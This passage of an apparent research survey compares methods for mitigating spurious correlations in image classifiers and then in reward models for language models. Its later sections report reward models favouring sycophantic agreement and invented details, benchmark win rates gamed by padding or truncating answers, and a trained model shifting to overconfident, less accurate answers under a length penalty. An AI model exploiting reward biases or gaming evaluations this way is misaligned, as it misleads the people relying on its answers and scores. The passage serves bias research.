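| Learning from Failure (LfF) | Unknown | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | Unknown | 52.1% | 94.1% | 58.6% |
| DebiAN | Unknown | 49.2% | 94.7% | 49.0% |

EnD and SoftCon both bring images of the same class closer together in the model's feature space when their attribute values differ. EnD takes those values from labels, while SoftCon estimates them with a bias-capturing model.

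BAdd gives the network the biasing attribute for free. During training, it adds a vector $b$ that represents the attribute to the image's own features $h(x)$, and the classification layer $c$ receives the sum:

$$\text{training: } \ell\big(c(h(x) + b),\, y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{use: } c(h(x))$$

Since $b$ already supplies what the background predicts, encoding the background in $h$ as well adds little. The vector $b$ usually comes from a bias-capturing model, but when such a model is hard to train, *BAdd* (2024) computes $b$ directly from the attribute labels.

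MAVias, the best method without bias labels, is 4 points below the best method with them on CelebA and 5 points below on UrbanCars, but ahead on Waterbirds. Methods that need the same information about the bias differ from each other by far more. Among methods that use labels, worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranges from 49% to 89%, so a developer who has labels but chooses the wrong method or settings can do much worse than one who has none.

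VB-Mitigator's results have no row for standard training, which makes some of these scores hard to interpret. EnD, LfF, spectral decoupling and DebiAN work in different ways, yet their average accuracies over the four groups are between 81.2% and 82.6% on CelebA and between 96.1% and 96.2% on Waterbirds. One explanation is that none of them changed the model much and standard training would have scored about the same.

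### Measuring reliance without groups

ImageNet-9 has no attribute labels, so nobody can compute worst-group accuracy on it. Instead, it has test sets of altered photographs. One places each object on a background from a random class, and another blacks out a box around the object so that only the background remains. Random guessing among the nine classes would be right about 11% of the time.

| Method | Original photographs | Random background | Background only |
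|---|---|---|---|
| MAVias | 96.9% | 89.6% | 21.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 98.2% | 88.9% | 31.4% |
| FLAC-B | 97.9% | 86.6% | 29.7% |
| JTT | 97.7% | 86.2% | 32.0% |
| DebiAN | 97.9% | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| LfF | 94.3% | 81.5% | 34.8% |
| SoftCon | 47.5% | 30.5% | 19.9% |

In the MAVias paper, which gives the same scores for MAVias and spectral decoupling, standard training reached 85.1% on random backgrounds. JTT, DebiAN and FLAC-B improved on that by at most 1.5 points, and LfF scored lower. SoftCon has the lowest accuracy on backgrounds alone, but only because it failed to learn the task. A developer therefore has to read that column together with the first one.

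These tests are possible only because someone suspected the background was a source of bias and cut out the objects. They cannot reveal a bias towards a feature that nobody thought to alter.

### The comparison tables of 2026

Two recent papers sort their results by access to attribute labels: Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE* (September), and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October). This table shows the highest worst-group accuracy each paper lists for each level of access.

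| Attribute labels | Waterbirds, September | CelebA, September | Waterbirds, October | CelebA, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Validation only | 92.9% | 88.8% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| None | 89.5% | 85.7% | – | – |
| None, standard training | 73.2% | 44.6% | 62.6% | 47.7% |

Removing the training labels lowers the score by less than a point, and removing the validation labels as well lowers it by about three. Both figures are based on the best of several methods, so they indicate what is achievable rather than what to expect from a method picked at random. These drops are also small compared with the variation between papers. The two scores for standard training on Waterbirds, which involves no mitigation, differ by more than 10 points.

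Part of the problem is that the scores come from many sources. Luo and colleagues copied the Waterbirds and CelebA baselines from earlier papers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* also used published numbers where they existed, and reran the other methods under a common tuning budget. Copying can also introduce errors, and the September table may contain one. It lists JTT's average accuracy on CelebA as 88.0% both with and without validation labels, which is unlikely given how differently the settings were chosen and that worst-group accuracy differs by 40 points.

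SAGE achieved the 89.5% and 85.7% without labels. It clusters the training images by their CLIP features, fine-tunes an image generator to produce images from each cluster, and adds extra images for the rare clusters. It then retrains the last layer on a generated set with equal numbers from each cluster. In a test on Waterbirds without the extra training images, worst-group accuracy was 84.1% with 8 images per cluster in this set, 88.6% with 12, and 85.9% with 16. A developer without attribute labels has no direct way to choose between these sizes, and the 4.5-point range is larger than the three points lost by doing without labels.

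Mistakes in the target labels can reduce robustness much more than missing attribute labels. The October paper randomly changed 10% of the training labels. Group DRO, with full attribute labels, fell from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 66.9% on CelebA. The paper's own method, which had attribute labels only for validation, fell by 1.5 and 2.8 points. But its validation labels stayed correct, which may be hard to arrange if the same people label the training and validation sets.

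### Why the benchmarks disagree

On Waterbirds, VB-Mitigator puts LfF 28 points above Group DRO. The September table puts it 12 points below.

| Method | VB-Mitigator | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 66.4% | 89.9% | 90.6% |
| JTT | 90.9% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| LfF | 94.4% | 78.0% | – |

Tuning explains much of Group DRO's low score. Sarridis and colleagues trained it with a weight penalty of 0.0001, the default in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. At that default, Group DRO reached only 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, well below its scores with a strong penalty. VB-Mitigator's 48.9% on CelebA is therefore about what would be expected from an under-regularised Group DRO. Sarridis and colleagues trained JTT with a penalty of 1, 10,000 times as strong, so its higher ranking in this benchmark is not evidence that attribute labels are unhelpful.

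LfF's 94.4% is harder to explain. Kirichenko and colleagues got only 91.9% from standard training on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background were unrelated, so LfF apparently did better on biased data than an ordinary network does on unbiased data. In the study by Jo and colleagues, correcting the mislabelled bird species in Waterbirds raised Group DRO's score by 3.5 points, so even a corrected dataset would probably not close a gap of 16 points. Stronger pretrained weights or an easier version of the images could be the cause, but the published settings are not detailed enough to tell. The January 2026 version of the VB-Mitigator paper by Sarridis and colleagues has the same numbers.

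The CelebA scores are not directly comparable either. VB-Mitigator uses a version of the dataset in which hair colour and sex agree for 90% of the images, and a smaller network than the September paper does. MAVias's 84.9% and SAGE's 85.7% therefore do not show which method is better.

Small differences are weak evidence, even within one study. On one task in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy differed by 7 points depending on whether it used true or inferred group labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical.

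The most reliable comparisons are between methods that VB-Mitigator trained with reasonable settings on CelebA and UrbanCars. On both datasets, BAdd, which uses labels, scores about four points higher than MAVias, which does not, and MAVias scores well above JTT. Separate heads, which also need labels, outperform MAVias only on UrbanCars. The Waterbirds column is not a sound basis for ranking the methods, nor is Group DRO's row for judging the value of labels.

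### Two biases in one photograph

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to test what happens when a model has more than one shortcut. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The model has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear against places like alleys, beside objects like fire hydrants, and country cars against forest roads, beside animals like cows.

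Each cue matches the class in 95% of the training images, and the two are independent within each class. Both therefore match in $0.95^2 = 90.25\%$ of the images, only the first matches in 4.75%, and only the second in another 4.75%. Neither matches in the remaining 0.25%, which is 10 of the 4,000 training images in each class.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) extends worst-group accuracy to such data by taking the minimum over every combination of the class and all the attributes:

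$$\min_{(y,\,a_1,\dots,a_M)} \Pr\big[f(x) = y \mid y, a_1, \dots, a_M\big]$$

On UrbanCars, this measure nearly always picks out the images in which both cues fail, so it does not show which cue the model relies on. Li, Evtimov and colleagues instead report how far accuracy falls below its average on the training mix. With standard training, it falls by 15.3 points when the background is unusual, 11.2 when the object is unusual and 69.2 when both are. A model that seems only mildly dependent on either cue can therefore still fail on most images when both are unusual.

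The drops and the training mix are enough to calculate the average accuracy over all eight groups, which can be checked against the average that Sarridis and colleagues report in VB-Mitigator.

| Method | From the Whac-A-Mole study | VB-Mitigator |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads, both attributes labelled | 88% | 89% |
| Spectral decoupling | 84% | 84% |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 81% | 82% |
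| DebiAN | 75% | 81% |
| LfF | 74% | 80% |
| Group DRO, both attributes labelled | 84% | 58% |

Three of the six agree to within about a point, which is good evidence that the scores on this dataset are reliable. Group DRO is the clear exception. Sarridis and colleagues attribute its failure to the presence of two biases, but the settings are a more likely cause, because it performed far better with the same two biases in the earlier study.

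### How a labelled bias hides an unknown one

Suppose a developer has recorded the background in UrbanCars but has not noticed the objects. Balancing the four groups of class and background makes the background useless for prediction, while the object still matches the class 95% of the time in every group. A model that used only the object would then be 95% accurate on each of the four recorded groups, but its accuracy would be zero on four of the eight true groups.

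Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this by giving methods labels for only one attribute. The next table shows accuracy, calculated from the reported drops, when only the background had labels.

| Images | Standard training | Group DRO | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Unusual background only | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| Unusual object only | 87% | 69% | 68% |
| Both unusual | 29% | 40% | 70% |
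| Average of the four rows | 75% | 75% | 83% |

Group DRO moved the model's errors from one attribute to the other and left the average unchanged. A developer who tested the model on held-out data with the same mix of objects as the training set would see only the improvement. Accuracy on images with an unusual background would rise from about 81% to 89%, because 95% of those images have a usual object.

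Across the four methods tested and both choices of label, the drop for the unlabelled attribute was between 1.2 and 3.9 times as large as with standard training. The worst case was subsampling with labels for the object only, which keeps 800 of the 8,000 images. Only 40 of those have an unusual background, which may be too few to keep the model from relying on the background.

The ratio can make a correction look worse than it is. Separate heads more than doubled the drop for unusual objects, but they also raised accuracy from 29% to 70% on images where both cues were unusual. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often each kind of image will appear in use.

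With labels for both attributes, separate heads had drops of at most 2.2 points, but their average accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to 89.0%. Subsampling with both sets of labels kept only 80 images, and its accuracy on that mix fell to 71.1%.

Methods that infer groups face the same problem, because a network learns the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, the standard model's predictions matched the background for 82.6% of the validation images and the object for 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The length of JTT's first training run therefore determines which bias it corrects.

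| First model trained for | Drop with unusual background | Drop with unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| JTT, one pass | 8.1 points | 13.3 points |
| JTT, two passes | 23.3 points | 5.3 points |

The same study found an unknown bias in ImageNet, which researchers had used for more than a decade. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a similar watermark to all the validation images, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

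They also report that correcting for texture or background made a network rely more on the watermark, which then raised carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the difference is three images. The overall drop in accuracy caused by the watermark barely changed. UrbanCars provides much better evidence that correcting one bias strengthens another.

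### Methods for several biases

Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble for attributes that are known but unlabelled. The developer supplies one augmentation for each attribute, such as swapping backgrounds between classes. The method trains a separate last layer for each augmentation on shared features, and another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars the drops were 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method needs no attribute labels, but the developer must list every bias and be able to alter each one. Altering them is easy in UrbanCars because its images consist of separate parts.

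Other methods require full labels. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) train one encoder for each known attribute and add the encoders' features to the image's own, much as BAdd does. They give more weight to the encoder features that most resemble the image's. They then discard the encoders' contribution and fine-tune the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the directions they found. They report gains of up to 8% in worst-group accuracy. An attribute without labels gets no encoder, so the method does not protect against it.

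Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) designed *Partition-and-Debias* to handle several unknown biases at once. They observed that a network represents texture mainly in its early layers and position and size in its later ones, so their method places a bias classifier and a target classifier at each of four depths and learns how to combine the four target predictions. On digits with seven biases, each matching the digit 95% of the time, it reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for standard training and 35.2% for LfF.

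Most of that gain seems to come from using several depths. A version with the classifiers but without the other debiasing steps reached 67.5%. LfF may do less harm than its low score suggests. The standard model started from ImageNet weights, and a similar network trained from scratch reached 33.7%, so LfF would look harmless if it was also trained from scratch. On face photographs with two biases, the new method and standard training both scored 74.3%. The new method also needs some bias-conflicting examples, which limits its use on data where every image follows the bias.

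More attribute values cause difficulties even when a single attribute is fully labelled. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) introduces a synthetic image dataset with four types of vehicle in four settings, giving 16 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8%. An earlier method that used exact outlines of the vehicles did well, as did the paper's own method, which learns to locate the vehicle and swaps the background. Knowing where the target is can be more useful than knowing the attribute's value.

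The table below lists what each status requires and how much robustness is lost. Losses are in points of worst-group accuracy relative to the best methods with full labels, except in the last row.

| Status | Required inputs | Main assumption | Typical loss | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and labelled | The attribute's value for every training example | The recorded groups are the ones that matter | None, by definition | Overfitting to small groups |
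| Labelled for validation only | A few hundred or more labelled examples | The validation groups resemble those in use | 0–1 for the best methods, 3–10 for JTT | Too few rare examples to choose settings reliably |
| Known but unlabelled | A description, an augmentation or a borrowed classifier | The tool responds to the attribute and not to the target | With FLAC, 5 on CelebA and 24 on UrbanCars | Errors concentrated on bias-conflicting examples |
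| Unknown | Inputs and target labels, often with a pretrained model | Errors, clusters or tags reveal the bias | 3–5 for the best methods, 14–40 for others on CelebA | Correcting a harmless attribute, or only one of several |
| One labelled, another unknown | Labels for the first attribute | No other attribute predicts the class | Drop for the unlabelled attribute 1.2–3.9 times as large | Recorded groups improve while hidden ones get worse |

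## How does the distinction apply to language models and reward models?

A language model that writes free text has no fixed set of classes to predict, so developers often train it on comparisons. People, or another model, read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to imitate these choices by giving each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula for the probability that the first of two answers wins:

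$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection).

For a reward model, the biasing attribute is a property of an answer, such as its length, its formatting or its agreement with the user. If annotators chose the longer answer more often than not, the reward model can learn to reward length. A language model trained with it then writes longer answers because they get higher scores, whereas a biased image classifier does not change the images it is tested on.

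### Length, where labels are free

Length is a known and labelled bias source because a program can compute it for every answer. The same is true of some formatting features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures length in characters and paragraph division by the number of line breaks.

The best-known correction applies to an evaluation. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 model compares a language model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Its result is a win rate, which a developer can raise by making the answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both sets of answers had the same length. They first fit a logistic regression to the evaluator's preferences:

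$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_{\text{len}}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta_{\text{len}})}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ the baseline, $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ the difference in length between their answers, and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on some instruction with an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and $\phi = 1$. Its log-odds of winning are 0.41, including 0.76 from the length term. Without that term, the log-odds fall to −0.35, which is a 41% chance of winning.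 Bias-balanced logits and the product of experts also include a term for the bias during fitting and drop it afterwards.

When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The next table compares length control with two alternatives. Agreement with people is the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. Sensitivity is the normalised standard deviation of the win rate across concise, standard and verbose prompts.

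| Metric | Agreement with people | Sensitivity to verbosity | Points gained by cutting bad answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaged over longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The rise in agreement from 0.94 to 0.98 is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for lower sensitivity.

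The method in the last row is the closest equivalent to balancing groups. It computes one win rate where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and another where it is shorter, then averages the two. If few answers fall on one side, that half of the average is unreliable and easy to manipulate. A developer can cut most answers to a few characters and leave only some good ones at normal length. The regression is also vulnerable because it can attribute the resulting losses to the answers' short length. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on $\phi$, which reduced this trick's gain from 22.2 points to 8.5.

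### Removing length from a reward model

Length control corrects a benchmark score after the fact, but a developer who trains on a reward model needs to correct the reward itself. Dubois and colleagues mention earlier work that trains a reward model to predict length alongside quality and to keep the two apart. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead correct a finished reward model. For each of a set of school maths problems, they had a language model write a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a wordier version of the correct one. The correction then has two steps:

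1. Average the reward model's internal features over the wordy correct solutions and over the concise correct ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is the direction $p$ that represents wordiness.
2. Remove that direction from the features $h$ of every answer before computing the score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\, p$$

P-ClArC does much the same to image classifiers. Because both sets of solutions are correct, the direction should contain little information about correctness.

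The oldest of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested rewarded wordiness. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, penalised it and more often ranked an incorrect solution above a correct but wordy one. Removing the direction reduced both errors and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

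A simple correlation between score and length would have been misleading here. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, penalised wordiness when correctness was held fixed, but its scores still correlated positively with length (+0.27) on RewardBench 2, possibly because longer answers in that dataset are better on average. A developer who pushed the correlation down to zero would probably have strengthened the penalty.

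Pooling answers to different prompts causes a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. The same-prompt correlation matters more because best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt.

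### Agreement with the user

Reward models can also favour answers that agree with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. Developers have known about it for years, but detecting it requires working out what the user believes and whether the answer endorses it, which a program can't do by counting characters. Agreement is therefore known but unlabelled, and a developer must either use a judge, usually another language model, or construct pairs whose labels are known in advance.

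Fein and colleagues built such pairs from questions with a known answer. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
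| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An unbiased model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa's two figures are almost equal, and it switched away from a correct answer in 40% of cases even when the user had suggested that answer. Its problem therefore seems to be general unreliability as much as sycophancy. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows sycophancy more clearly.

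When Fein and colleagues removed a direction from the features, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. An answer that agrees with a well-informed user is usually correct, so the features for agreement and correctness overlap. Constructed pairs can supply the labels, but they do not separate agreement from correctness.

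### Searching the preference data

When nobody has named the attribute, a developer can search the preference data for patterns. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this in four steps:

1. Convert both answers in each pair to vectors and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network describes each pair with about 4 active features out of 32.
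3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, and keep the description only if it predicts where the feature is active on new pairs.
4. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. In votes from LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 points, and refusing lowered it by 31. Many of the refused requests were harmful, so users were voting for the unsafe answer. Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to teach helpful and harmless behaviour. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore trains on contradictory signals.

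Three checks support the features. The features predict preferences about two-thirds as well as a full reward model, measured as improvement over chance. At least one active feature matched the annotator's own written explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful. These checks do not prove that a feature caused the choice. In one dataset, answers that mentioned sustainability lost 34 points, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

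Movva and colleagues then used the refusal feature to correct a reward model during training. They swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest and trained the model on the relabelled data. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and accuracy on the rest did not change significantly. The developer in this case wants refusals to affect the reward, but in the opposite direction, so balancing the data would have been the wrong remedy because it aims to make refusals irrelevant.

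*UNMASK*, the method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also recovered length, formatting and refusal patterns from RewardBench 2 without being told what to look for. The test involved no reward model, so it shows which shortcuts are present in the data but not whether any model uses them. Searching the data can also miss biases from other sources, such as pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that reward models built on Llama favour words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favour words related to communion, even with identical preference data and training.

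### Searching the reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search the reward model directly. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it to an answer raises the score on average, while a second language model acting as judge prefers the answer without it. The search works as follows:

1. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain high scores.
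2. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute and change as little else as possible.
3. The reward model and the judge evaluate both versions.
4. A language model proposes variations on the most promising attributes, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The rewriting makes this a stricter test than the keyword methods for images, which mostly compare different images with and without an attribute.

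The search produced 17 candidates for Skywork-Llama-8B from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on unseen prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search reached it through spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalised, so a search without repeated variation would probably have missed it. Following up another candidate, Wang and colleagues found that invented details about fictitious events raised the score by 2.5 points. Some preferences depended on the topic. Lists barely changed the score on a broad mix of prompts (+0.02) but raised it by 2.3 points on requests for how-to guides.

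Under this definition, the judge decides what is undesirable. One confirmed "bias" is suggesting a mental health professional to a distressed user who believes in a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. If the judge shares a preference with the reward model, the search cannot count that preference as a bias. Wang and colleagues also planted artificial biases to test whether the first step would propose them. It did so most reliably when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute, and it cannot propose an attribute that never appears in them.

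Once a search has named an attribute, developers can treat it as known. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six suspect patterns in one reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, and used them to build fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this data improved three reward models on two bias tests and largely preserved their general ability. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the final linear layer and chooses which attributes to correct for each new dataset. Choosing them per dataset suits preferences that vary by topic, such as the preference for lists. Across five reward models, *BiasReducer* raised accuracy on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

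### Open-DeBias and social bias

Researchers working on social bias in language models also have to decide which attributes to include. Most methods cover a fixed list, such as sex, race and religion. Rani, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Open-DeBias*, try to cover categories that nobody listed in advance. They gave 150,000 image captions to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which named possible biases for each caption, wrote a question about each bias and noted whether the caption contained the answer. Clustering and cleaning left 473,602 questions in 31 categories, from race and age to weather and meal times. Every question has "unknown" as an option, which is correct whenever the caption does not give the answer.

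The method trains small added modules, called adapters, and leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. Each of five adapters learns from 300 questions in one category, and a further layer learns to combine them. For questions that the text does not settle, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + 0.1\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The first term rewards answering "unknown". In the second, $p_{\text{other}}$ is the distribution over the remaining options and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, so this term penalises the model for favouring "the boy" over "the girl" even when it answers "unknown".

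DeBERTa with the adapters averaged 89% accuracy on eight categories absent from the adapters' training, compared with 59% for the same model trained only on ordinary reading comprehension. Rani and colleagues also trained adapters on five categories of BBQ, an established test of social bias. On ambiguous questions in the other four categories, these adapters were 96.5% accurate, compared with 47.5% for BMBI, a method introduced in *Mitigating Bias for Question Answering Models by Tracking Bias Influence* (Ma, Kao and colleagues, 2023). BMBI estimates bias from a few reference questions per category, whereas Open-DeBias was trained on 2,500 BBQ questions with their correct answers, so the two methods had different information.

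Much of the gain may come from learning when to answer "unknown". That skill doesn't depend on the topic, which would explain why it transfers so well. A control trained on neutral questions with an "unknown" option would show how much of the improvement is a reduction in bias, but Rani and colleagues' main comparisons do not include one. Results are more mixed on CrowS-Pairs, which has no "unknown" option and measures how often a model favours the more stereotyped of two sentences. The ideal is 50%. The average distance from 50% fell from 13.6 to 10.2 points for DeBERTa and from 17.6 to 9.8 for RoBERTa. But RoBERTa went from above 50% in all nine categories to below 50% in six, so part of its bias had reversed.

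Gemini had named all the held-out categories, so they are also not strictly unknown. The test shows that training on some named categories helps with others.

### Which assumptions carry over from classifiers?

Work on image classifiers usually assumes that the target labels are right and that only their correlation with the attribute is misleading. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, a waterbird shown on land is still correctly labelled a waterbird. Preference labels can themselves be biased, because annotators may choose an answer for its length or formatting. Giving more weight to rare pairs cannot fully correct such labels, so Movva and colleagues changed them.

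Groups are harder to define as well. A comparison has no class, and length has no natural categories. A developer could sort pairs by whether the better answer $y^+$ is longer or shorter than the worse one $y^-$, and take the lower of the two accuracies:

$$\min_{s \,\in\, \{\text{longer},\, \text{shorter}\}} \Pr\big[r(x, y^+) > r(x, y^-) \,\mid\, y^+ \text{ is } s\big]$$

A reward model that scored only length would get 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The test is reasonable, but it treats a one-word difference in length the same as a thousand-word difference, and it needs reliable labels for which answer is better.

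Some attributes are also partly legitimate grounds for a higher score. A longer answer may contain a necessary explanation, so making scores fully independent of length is seldom the right goal. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had equal length is a simplification. Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal, that length should not affect the scores of equally correct answers. This works for maths problems but is hard to apply to essays.

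The largest difference is that the language model adapts to the correction. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens (word fragments). Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither of these side effects, so the penalty was responsible. They call this effect reward bias substitution, and it resembles the UrbanCars results, where correcting for the background made classifiers rely more on the object. The rise in confidence may not have caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning.

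No counterpart of worst-group accuracy on a fixed test set can reliably detect whether correcting a reward model has moved its bias elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, one that moves the bias and one that overcorrects can all get identical scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the answers, the reward model and the correction the same and varies only the language model that training starts from. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to use the reward model to train a language model or select answers, both before and after the correction, then compare the resulting answers' quality and other attributes, such as confidence and agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with all of these results reported. Even the full comparison covers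 only the measured attributes, so the bias may still have moved to one that nobody has identified.
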